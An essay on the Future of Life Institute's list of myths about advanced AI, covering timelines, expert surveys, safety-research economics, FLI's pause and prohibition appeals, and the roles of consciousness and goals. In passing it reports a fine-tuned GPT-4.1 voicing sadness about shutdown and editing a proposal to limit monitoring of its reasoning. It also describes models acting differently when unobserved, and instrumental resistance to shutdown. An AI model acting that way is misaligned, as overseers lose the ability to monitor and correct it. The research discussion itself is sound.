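# The Future of Life Institute's list of myths about advanced AI

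## What the list says and where it came from

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* is a web page that lists common beliefs about artificial intelligence that the institute considers mistaken, with a short correction for each. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, published nearly the same text in the first chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017), his book about the long-term future of AI. Tegmark writes that nobody knows when machines will overtake human intelligence, and that well-informed people do worry about it. They worry about very capable systems with the wrong goals, and such systems need not be conscious, evil or robotic to be dangerous.

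### FLI and its vocabulary

Tegmark founded FLI in spring 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. About thirty people from the Boston area came to a first meeting at his house. Tegmark writes that they broadly agreed FLI should start by making AI safety research (work on getting AI systems to do what people want) mainstream. Until then, he writes, many AI researchers had dismissed talk of risk as scaremongering, and some who worried kept quiet for fear of looking like technophobes.

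The subject reached the newspapers that same year. Tegmark wrote an opinion piece with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The *New York Times* rejected it, but the *Huffington Post* put it at the top of its front page. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on what might happen if machines became smarter than people, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates also gave warnings. In January 2015, FLI brought leading AI researchers to a beach resort in Puerto Rico for a conference closed to the press. The conference produced an open letter, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which thousands of people signed.

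Tegmark sorts people in this debate by when they expect superhuman AI, if ever, and whether they think it will be a good thing. Techno-sceptics, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, think it is so far off that worrying now is silly. Digital utopians, such as Larry Page of Google, expect it within a century or so and welcome it. Members of the beneficial-AI movement, including Tegmark, also think it may come this century, but believe that a good outcome will take hard work on safety. He considers all three to be serious schools of thought that include world-leading experts. His diagram also shows Luddites, who are sure the outcome will be bad and oppose AI, but he doesn't name any.

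The book has a table of definitions because Tegmark blames many quarrels about AI on people using one word in two senses. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Narrow AI can accomplish only a few kinds of goals, such as playing chess or driving a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any cognitive task at least as well as people can, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. The web list mostly calls superintelligence "superhuman AI". The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because a forecaster could easily expect them to arrive decades apart. Tegmark asks how long machines will take to "greatly supersede" human intelligence, but he answers with surveys about when they will match it.

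In the narrow sense used in the list, a machine has a goal if the simplest explanation of its behavior is that it is pursuing a target, whether or not it feels any purpose. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what people want. Writers in this field also speak of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term does not appear in the list, but it does appear in some of the writings that came before it.

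### The myths in order

The first myths on the list are about when superhuman AI will arrive. Tegmark says nobody knows this with great certainty, so he counts as myths both the belief that it is bound to come this century and the belief that it is bound not to. Against the first he cites a long record of hype, including the hope, in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, that ten men could make a significant advance on machine intelligence in one summer. Against the second he cites eminent scientists who ruled things out too soon. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Some people go further and hold that physics forbids superhuman AI. Tegmark answers that a brain is an arrangement of quarks and electrons, and that no known law rules out a more intelligent one. The last myth about dates is that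 people who worry about superhuman AI think it is only a few years away. Tegmark replies that most of those on record guess it is at least decades away.

The list's introduction also includes the timing of human-level AI among the "fascinating controversies" on which leading experts disagree. This does not contradict the myths about timing, because Tegmark objects to certainty about the date, not to estimates with honest error bars.

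The next two myths are about the controversy. One is that only Luddites who know little about AI worry about it or support safety research. The other is that supporting this research is hugely controversial. Tegmark argues that a non-negligible risk is enough to justify modest spending on it, as with home insurance. He suspects that the press makes the two sides look further apart than they are by quoting people out of context.

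The myths about risk start from a newspaper headline in which Hawking warns of a rise of robots. Tegmark finds three confusions packed into stories of this kind:

- **Consciousness.** What a superintelligent system does will affect people, and how it feels will not. A related myth is that machines cannot have goals, to which he opposes the heat-seeking missile.
- **Evil.** The worry is competence in pursuit of the wrong goals. People who flood an anthill to build a dam bear the ants no malice.
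- **Robots.** A misaligned intelligence would need an internet connection and no body. Here the related myth is that machines cannot control humans, and his counterexample is that humans control tigers by being smarter than they are.

Tegmark wants readers to move past these myths and argue about the questions listed in the introduction, which cover jobs, the arrival of human-level AI, whether an intelligence explosion would follow (a rapid run of AI systems designing better AI systems), and whether to welcome or fear these developments. He had raised much the same questions in an essay for Edge, an online magazine of scientists' opinions, when FLI was newly formed. The closing section, "The Interesting Controversies", is more about what readers want than what they expect. Its questions include whether to develop autonomous weapons, whether a jobless society of leisure would be a good one,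 and whether to create superintelligent life and spread it through the cosmos. The list of myths does not cover the size of the risk, so a reader could accept every correction and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

*Life 3.0* also has a chart, "Common myths about superintelligent AI", that sets myths against facts. At the end of the chapter, Tegmark repeats the myths in short form and combines the two opposite beliefs about dates into one, "Superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable/impossible." The others are that "Only Luddites worry about AI", that the concern is about AI "turning evil and/or conscious" and is "just years away", that "Robots are the main concern", and that AI "can't control humans and can't have goals". He leaves out the myth that safety research is hugely controversial.

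### Four versions and their dates

The list appears in two places on FLI's website. It has its own page, and it is included in full in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a longer introduction to the subject with translations into six languages. The two texts are almost identical and share a doubled "of" in the opening paragraph. Most of the web text is written in an institutional voice, but the passage on robots uses "I" in a sentence sympathising with Rodney Brooks. The same sentence appears in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, so he very probably wrote the web text too.

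He made small changes for the book. He changed "superhuman AI" to "superhuman AGI", named the *Daily Mail* as the source of the Hawking headline, and added a reference to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* to the argument about an AI hiring unwitting humans. Both versions mention a poll of AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference on when human-level AI would be at least 50% likely, but the web text gives the median answer as 2045 and the book gives 2055. Neither explains the difference. Elsewhere on the longer page, the Future of Life Institute writes that most researchers at the conference guessed a date before 2060, which fits either figure.

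The fourth version is a short video by MinutePhysics, a YouTube channel that explains physics with drawings. FLI sponsored it, and Tegmark is the guest. In the transcript on VoiceTube, a site for language learners, he covers the missile, the ants and the "decades away" estimate, but leaves out the Luddites and the dispute over whether superintelligence is inevitable or impossible. He adds that cats and dogs, unlike ants, have done well at aligning their goals with those of humans, and that people facing a superintelligence would be better off in the position of cats and dogs than in that of ants. He thinks an AI that adopts human goals would be better still. The video refers to FLI's conference at Asilomar, California, as recent, so it dates from 2017 or soon after.

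The web pages are harder to date. The Future of Life Institute's *Our content*, an index on its site, dates the longer page to 14 November 2015 and the separate list to 7 August 2016. These dates may be unreliable, because the same index gives November 2021 for the entry on *Life 3.0*, a book that came out in August 2017. The site also dates the Puerto Rico open letter to 28 October 2015, although the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a post from 1 February of that year, already mentions experts signing it. Some of the dates may record when somebody created or moved a page. The separate list was online by March 2017, so the web text came before the book.

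FLI has edited the longer page since 2015. It now links to talks from the 2017 Asilomar conference, recommends *Life 3.0* and the MinutePhysics video, and has a passage on "Slaughterbots", FLI's name for autonomous weapons that select and kill human targets. The older argument remains, but one part of it no longer matches FLI's policy. FLI still writes there that technology is in a race with the wisdom to manage it, and that the best way to win is "not to impede" the technology but to speed up the wisdom through safety research. In 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

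### Earlier lists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, answered critics with a list of misconceptions before Tegmark did. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, published in November 2014, replied to an online discussion among scientists and writers. The first misconception was that the case for worry rests on exponential progress or on human-level AI arriving within about twenty years. MIRI replied, as Tegmark later would, that the safety problem may itself take decades to solve. The second was that AI systems would want to wipe people out. MIRI gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which would turn all available resources into computers and remove anybody able to interfere. MIRI also anticipated Tegmark's item on robots in a footnote.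 The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had argued that a machine's physical equipment matters more than its AI, and MIRI compared this to crediting humanity's rule over the planet to its muscles.

MIRI's third point, which has no counterpart in Tegmark's list, was that improving oneself, acquiring resources and resisting changes to one's goals are useful steps towards almost any final goal, so an advanced system would tend to take them whatever its purpose. The anthill example shows that a powerful agent can do harm without malice, but it takes something like MIRI's third point to explain why so many different goals would lead to harm.

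Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, reached a wider audience in December 2014 with *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. He advised readers to doubt confident claims that human-level AI is near and confident claims that it is very far off, an early version of Tegmark's pair of opposite myths. The two mistakes he described were thinking that the case for worry assumes AI is coming soon, and thinking that the danger is a machine that will "wake up" and turn malicious. He also conceded, as Tegmark's list does not, that correcting these mistakes does not establish that AI is a serious existential threat, since the technical problems may prove easier than they look, or the world may cooperate to deal with them as it did with ozone-damaging chemicals.

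Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute drew up a longer list in 2015, after some misleading articles had quoted him, and added three myths from Muehlhauser. He rejected the ideas that Terminator robots would be involved, that people worried about AI want to stop AI research, and that they are certain of doom. Tegmark's list includes myths similar to these three ideas, but not to some others Armstrong rejected, such as the beliefs that one simple trick would solve the whole problem and that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral.

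Both of those also appear in Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, which George Dvorsky wrote in March 2016, during the match in which Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Dvorsky quoted Armstrong at length and followed each "myth" with a "reality", much like the chart in *Life 3.0*. He covered consciousness and the confusion of AI with robotics, and he too paired opposite errors, calling it a myth that superintelligence will destroy humanity and a myth that it will be friendly. He differed from Tegmark on two points. Dvorsky thought it was a matter of time before computers excelled at nearly every human activity, while Tegmark insisted that nobody knows. Dvorsky also called the fear of mass job losses a myth, while Tegmark counted the future of work among the controversies worth having. If FLI's longer page already contained the list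 in November 2015, the list predates Dvorsky's article and may have influenced it, rather than the reverse.

Tegmark (2017) thanks Rob Bensinger, who had compiled a similar list, in the acknowledgments of *Life 3.0* for comments on parts of the manuscript. But the two myths about controversy owe more to FLI's own disputes. In April 2015, Galef (2015) complained on FLI's website, in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, that certain news articles made top AI researchers seem divided over whether safety was worth studying. He pointed to a radio programme on which Russell, Tegmark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's head of research, had all stressed how much they agreed. The Luddite charge came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. FLI replied in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener,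 Bill Gates and Elon Musk are Luddites, the word has lost its meaning.

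## When superhuman AI might arrive, and who worries about it

### The argument from physics

Tegmark's reply to people who think superhuman AI is impossible takes up one sentence of the list. It is easier to judge with the steps written out:

1. A human brain consists of ordinary matter, which obeys the laws of physics.
2. A brain is intelligent because of the computing that this matter does.
3. No known law of physics makes the brain's arrangement of matter the best possible one for the job.
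4. So some other arrangement of matter could be more intelligent than a person.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Tegmark made this step explicit in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), a radio interview in which he said that intelligence "is all about information processing" and called the brain a biological computer. Someone who believes that thought depends on a soul or a living body will reject this. But since Tegmark defines intelligence by what a system can accomplish, an objector has to name something no machine could accomplish, and saying that a machine would have no inner life isn't enough. The third step is easier to defend, because the size of the skull and the energy available from food limit a brain but not a computer.

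The conclusion that superhuman AI is possible in principle doesn't tell us when or how it could be built. Physics allows nuclear fusion, which powers the sun, yet Tegmark lists fusion power plants among the promises that technologists failed to keep. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) respects this limit, saying that nobody knows when "(or even if)" machines will reach human level in all cognitive tasks. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) is less careful. It says that no natural law or barrier to technical progress rules out AGI, and that the institute "therefore" assumes AGI is possible "and sooner than many expected". Physics supports the assumption that AGI is possible, but the assumption that it will arrive sooner than many expected needs evidence about the pace of progress.

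### Failed forecasts

Tegmark's other argument about dates is that past forecasts have failed, from the Dartmouth optimists to Rutherford. He also cites the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. The Dartmouth example is weaker than it looks, because hoping for progress on at least one of several problems is far from predicting superhuman AI. A few chosen cases also cannot show how often experts are wrong. Plenty of scientists have correctly said that something could not be done, but those predictions make less interesting stories. The examples justify wide error bars but don't establish how wide they should be.

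Scored forecasts are better evidence, and some now exist. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at predicting events) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its report on a survey from late 2025, says that AI systems had exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

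The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case from the spring of 2026. Panelists predicted the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR in hours of expert human work. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

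So when AI progress has surprised people recently, it has mostly been faster than they expected, but this doesn't settle whose long-range forecasts to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups did about equally well at predicting what AI would do in 2025. The group that expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

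### Surveys of researchers

When Tegmark wrote the list, there was little evidence on expert opinion. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The web list relies on the 2015 Puerto Rico poll, in which the median answer was 2045 and some respondents guessed hundreds of years or more. Those respondents had accepted invitations to an AI safety conference, so they were a poor sample of the field.

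In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted a much larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The result was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2060 in their 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year.

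The 2047 figure should be treated with caution, because the same survey also produced a much later date. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the forecast for even odds was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are almost seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though one possible cause is that the second group first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

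The form of the question mattered too. People put even odds on high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when they had to name a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they had to name a probability for a given year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points to another oddity. The researchers' forecasts implied a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s, but their median estimate of the chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%.

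The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 is the more recent of the two, though its panel isn't limited to AI researchers. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

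People can easily lose the "if" when they quote the 2050 figure. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance only some years later. This is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Strangely, a panel asked about non-physical work gave a later date than researchers asked about every task. The difference probably comes from who answered, and from having to predict a majority verdict as well as the technology.

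Neither survey's main question was about superintelligence, the subject of the list, but Grace and colleagues did ask how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions after reaching high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Based on these estimates, someone who expects human-level AI in 2047 could reasonably expect superintelligence in the 2070s.

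Surveys like these may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. Tegmark's main claim about timing still holds up, since experts disagree by decades and some give inconsistent answers when the question changes.

### "At least decades away"

The list's claim that worried people do not expect superhuman AI within a few years is out of date. In October 2025, Tegmark told The World that estimates of the time left were "two, five or 10 years", depending on whom one asked. He said he was "very humble" about the date, but that people had more or less stopped talking about 50 or 100 years.

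FLI's own publicity went further. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release for FLI's statement on superintelligence, Hardin (2026) wrote that leading AI experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. The sentence gives no margin of error and doesn't mention experts who disagree, so a reader who had learned from the list to distrust certainty about dates would have reason to object to it.

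Others have moved in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, who has a commercial interest in AI as the head of OpenAI, would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that can do things people cannot. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who say superintelligence may arrive as soon as the next year. Such dates sound less eccentric than they would have in 2015, because AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

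Some worried people still give later dates. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI is 2038. By this he means AI able to take over the world or at least double the pace of science. He can't rule it out within nine months. Even 2038 is only twelve years away, not "decades". Tegmark called it a myth that people who worry about superhuman AI think it is only years away, but this now fairly describes many of the people he was defending.

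His point still holds, because the case for safety research never depended on a near date. But a shorter timeline makes his premise that the safety problems might take decades to solve much more alarming. If they do take decades and superhuman AI arrives within ten years, research that starts today will finish too late.

### Insurance and safety research

Tegmark's comparison of safety research with home insurance invites a calculation. All the numbers in the examples that follow are invented.

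A $300,000 house with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of $300. If insurance costs $400, the owner loses $100 a year on average by buying it, but may still be right to do so because it protects against a ruinous loss. The chance of fire only has to be large enough to make the premium reasonable.

For safety research, let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe, *L* the size of the loss, *r* the fraction of the risk that the research removes, and *C* the cost. The research is worth its cost on average if

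*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, is 1%, that the loss, *L*, is $100 trillion (a crude way to price a catastrophe), and that safety research costs $1 billion. If the research removes one hundredth of the risk, the expected benefit is $10 billion, ten times the cost. If it removes one thousandth, it breaks even. This is why Tegmark can say that people need only think the risk is non-negligible to support a modest investment.

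The home-insurance comparison leaves out *r*. Insurance is worth having even though it does nothing to prevent a fire, because the insurer pays afterwards. Nobody would be left to pay out after human extinction. Safety research is more like rewiring the house, which is a waste of money if the electrician is no good. If *r* is zero, the research has no benefit however large *p* is, and *r* could be negative if the research helps developers build dangerous systems sooner. So a sceptic can accept that the risk is real and still ask for evidence that the research works.

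Many experts put *p* well above negligible. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Still, 68% of all those surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters thought AI more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050, although such an event could fall far short of extinction. At the high end, the AI safety researcher Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

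Tegmark also seems to have been right that support for safety research is not very controversial, at least among researchers. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that work on reducing the risks of AI should have higher priority. But saying so in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, and people who agree on "more" may disagree about how much, or about which risks.

To illustrate a quarrel he considered false, Tegmark cited Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for comparing worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. According to the Future of Life Institute, Ng does care about safety but expects superhuman AI to arrive later, so he puts nearer problems first. That is a plausible explanation of a dispute over research budgets, but a less convincing one of a dispute over whether to stop AI development.

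### From "not to impede" to a prohibition

In 2015, FLI had little reason to ask anybody to stop developing AI. It wrote in its FAQ that nobody yet knew whether AI would be more like the internet, with large benefits and fairly small risks, or more like nuclear technology. Given that uncertainty, FLI could reasonably support research, which fits its advice "not to impede" the technology.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand,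 predict or reliably control. It said that the careful planning FLI had hoped for was "not happening", and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions for everyone.

FLI launched its second appeal, a call to prohibit superintelligence, on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* says that many leading companies now aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement calls for prohibiting development until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support, and these conditions may never be met, so it isn't unfair to call it a ban.

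Justifying a pause takes much stronger premises than justifying a research grant, because a pause costs far more. In the earlier invented example, a 1% risk of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $1 trillion. If a pause delayed $5 trillion worth of benefits, such as new medicines, it would cost five times what it saved, even if it removed the whole risk. If the risk is 20% and the pause removes half of it, the expected saving is $10 trillion and the pause is worth it. Somebody who gives great weight to future generations would set *L* far higher and might favour a pause even at 1%. People who agree that the risk is "non-negligible" can therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

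One laboratory can do useful safety research alone, but a pause also requires other developers to take part. If it binds only careful developers, careless ones may take the lead. In 2023, FLI answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is probably true, but six months is also very short for solving safety problems that FLI had said might take decades. FLI conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than the pause, but said the pause could help build the political will for them. The prohibition in the 2025 statement has no end date, so FLI's argument about other countries no longer applies. A prohibition would need international agreement and some way of checking compliance.

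Tegmark's case that this is feasible rests on precedent. In 2023 FLI pointed to the scientists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. In 2025 Tegmark cited human cloning, which countries banned even though it could have been very profitable. He says the heads of AI companies tell him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable and that only they can build it safely. The list had called it a myth that superhuman AI is bound to arrive this century, and he was now making much the same point against the people building it. Cloning is an encouraging example, but no government believed that a rival would dominate the world by developing it first.

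FLI also cites a US poll it released with the statement, in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. From this, Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race.

FLI still wants companies to develop AI tools for medicine, energy and other specific problems. In 2015, Armstrong denied that people worried about AI want to stop AI research. His denial still holds for FLI on most AI research, but FLI does want to stop attempts to build superintelligence. People can support stopping those attempts without expecting them to succeed soon. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord backs a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States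 and China, though he thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He argues that work on institutions and treaties should start now because they take years to build.

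## Consciousness, goals, evil and robots

### The driverless car

In the list, Tegmark argues that an AI system can hurt people through what it does but not through what it feels, and that we can find out what it does without knowing whether it feels anything. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian causes the same injuries whether or not it has experiences. He concludes that consciousness is "irrelevant to AI risk".

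Stuart Russell makes the point more sharply in a passage that VanRullen quotes in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025). If you analyze a program and find that running it will destroy the human race, learning that it will also be conscious doesn't change your prediction. That is true, but only because you already know what the program will do. Nobody can predict everything a large AI system will do by reading its code, so it still makes sense to ask whether consciousness, even if it isn't necessary for danger, would make dangerous behavior more or less likely.

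There is a strong case that consciousness is unnecessary for AI to be dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects when people are monitoring it and behaves differently when they are not, which requires no inner experience. Consciousness isn't sufficient either. VanRullen points out that adding it to a system with little ability would produce a conscious system with little ability. He treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and thinks that existential risk, to a first approximation, depends only on intelligence.

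He also describes two ways this approximation could fail. First, a conscious AI might feel empathy for people and so be less inclined to harm them, and at least two companies say they want to create artificial consciousness partly for this reason. But humans are conscious, and VanRullen concedes that most existential threats so far have come from them. Second, some advanced abilities might require consciousness, in which case companies could not reach AGI without creating it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives some support to this idea, finding that the features that count as signs of consciousness closely resemble those that general intelligence would need. Even then, the danger would come from the abilities, and consciousness would only be a sign that a system had them.

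Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues that people would be safer with AI that is provably not conscious. Such a system, if it knew this about itself, would have no selfish moral reason to resist being shut down and no grounds for seeing itself as humanity's rightful successor. He therefore wants engineers to design networks to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply. The proposal's weakness is that it works best on an AI that already cares about doing right. MIRI's imaginary machine for calculating digits of pi would resist shutdown whatever it believed about its inner life, because shutdown would stop the calculation. Hoel accepts that deception and other alignment problems would remain.

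*Consciousness Cluster* studied how training a model to say it is conscious affects its other preferences. Researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies having feelings, on 600 short examples to say it was conscious while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that did not appear in the training data. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, disliked having its reasoning monitored and said it deserved moral consideration. When a simulated user invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It did this openly, kept helping with tasks it said it disliked, and did not sabotage any of them. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, changed in the same directions, but less.

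This experiment suggests that training a model to make claims about its own consciousness can change its attitude to human control, which is relevant to risk. It is no evidence either way on whether GPT-4.1 is conscious. Human beliefs about AI consciousness may also affect risk. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that if society protected AI systems as conscious beings, it would become harder to step in when they did harm. Tegmark could more easily have defended the claim that AI can be dangerous without being conscious than his claim that consciousness is irrelevant to the danger.

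### The heat-seeking missile

The missile has a goal under Tegmark's narrow definition, and its lack of a sense of purpose makes it no less dangerous to the person it is chasing.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, took the opposite view in a 2017 article on why AI is not an existential threat. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who held that an AI without feelings would be "unable to want to do anything at all", let alone fight off human resistance. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replied that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward by a shoe needs no feelings to wreck a city. Torres also mentioned word processors that correct spelling and the heat-seeking missile, an example borrowed from the scholar Olle Häggström. Torres had written for FLI, and the article cited Tegmark's list.

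The bulldozer is a poor example because it shows only that a machine can do harm without a goal, which Chorost did not deny. The missile is a better one, since it corrects its course when its target tries to escape. Chorost could still say that the missile only carries out the wishes of whoever fired it. But people who worry about misaligned AI fear systems that pursue something their makers did not want, and such systems would be no less of a problem for their makers if they didn't "really" want it either.

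The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised a more careful objection in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that a computer follows simple instructions, and that the complexity of the results, even when we can't understand them, is not evidence of desire. If an AI seems to pursue goals, that is "a property of its training". He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much. One reader asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computing, and if they don't, why computing can't produce something that acts as if it had desires. Another asked whether sycophancy and other agent-like behavior make it more useful to explain language models in terms of beliefs and aims, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed for systems too complicated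 to explain in other ways.

Fortnow and Tegmark disagree less than they appear to, because a goal in Tegmark's narrow sense can be a property of training. But Fortnow is right that the word "goal" can mislead. We usually expect a person with a goal to plan, persist and make some attempt to deal with obstacles in advance. A missile chases one target for a short time. It doesn't stockpile fuel or try to stop engineers from switching it off, whereas writers who fear superintelligence expect it to do such things.

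Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, examined this gap in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She describes a rough spectrum of goal-directedness, from a thermostat to a system that always does whatever best achieves one objective, and which might build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect the result. But a system can also make a result more likely without searching for every way to do so. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a great many if-then rules, with no tendency to invent new strategies or improve itself. Short-term goals are safer too, since someone who only wants to win their current chess game has no use for a fortune. She also expects buyers to avoid the most single-minded systems if these cause trouble.

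The AI agents that now finish day-long software jobs plan over many steps, so they are further along this spectrum than a missile, though people still give them limited tasks. The missile shows that a machine can have a goal without having feelings. The conclusion that a machine would seize resources and resist correction also depends on MIRI's point that doing so is useful for almost any goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats that point as a separate part of the argument.

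### The anthill

Tegmark's comparison with the anthill depends on his definition of intelligence, under which a superintelligent system would be very good at achieving its goals. People would therefore lose if those goals were incompatible with their own.

Other writers had made the same point before *Life 3.0* by contrasting malevolence with indifference, and Armstrong and Dvorsky had made similar points. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, Eden (2016) concludes that the risks of AI "arise from indifference, *not* malevolence". He says nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films and consider the spontaneous emergence of hostile AI highly implausible.

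Shermer thought the worriers were wrong about machines' goals. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who accused them of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Pinker argued that goals are separate from intelligence, so a smart machine need not want to dominate anyone. Tegmark agrees that they are separate, which is why he doesn't expect intelligence to make a machine kind. Both conclusions follow, because a machine whose goals could be almost anything need not want power for its own sake or care about us.

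A lot depends on how close an AI's goals must be to ours. Torres says that getting human values 90% right may not be enough, just as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number doesn't reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. Grace doubts that values work like this, because people's values differ and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but an AI trained on many photographs hardly ever does. Her comparison is reassuring about small errors in learning but, as she acknowledges, it doesn't cover a system that understands what its trainers want and only pretends to want it too.

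### Models trained on bad code

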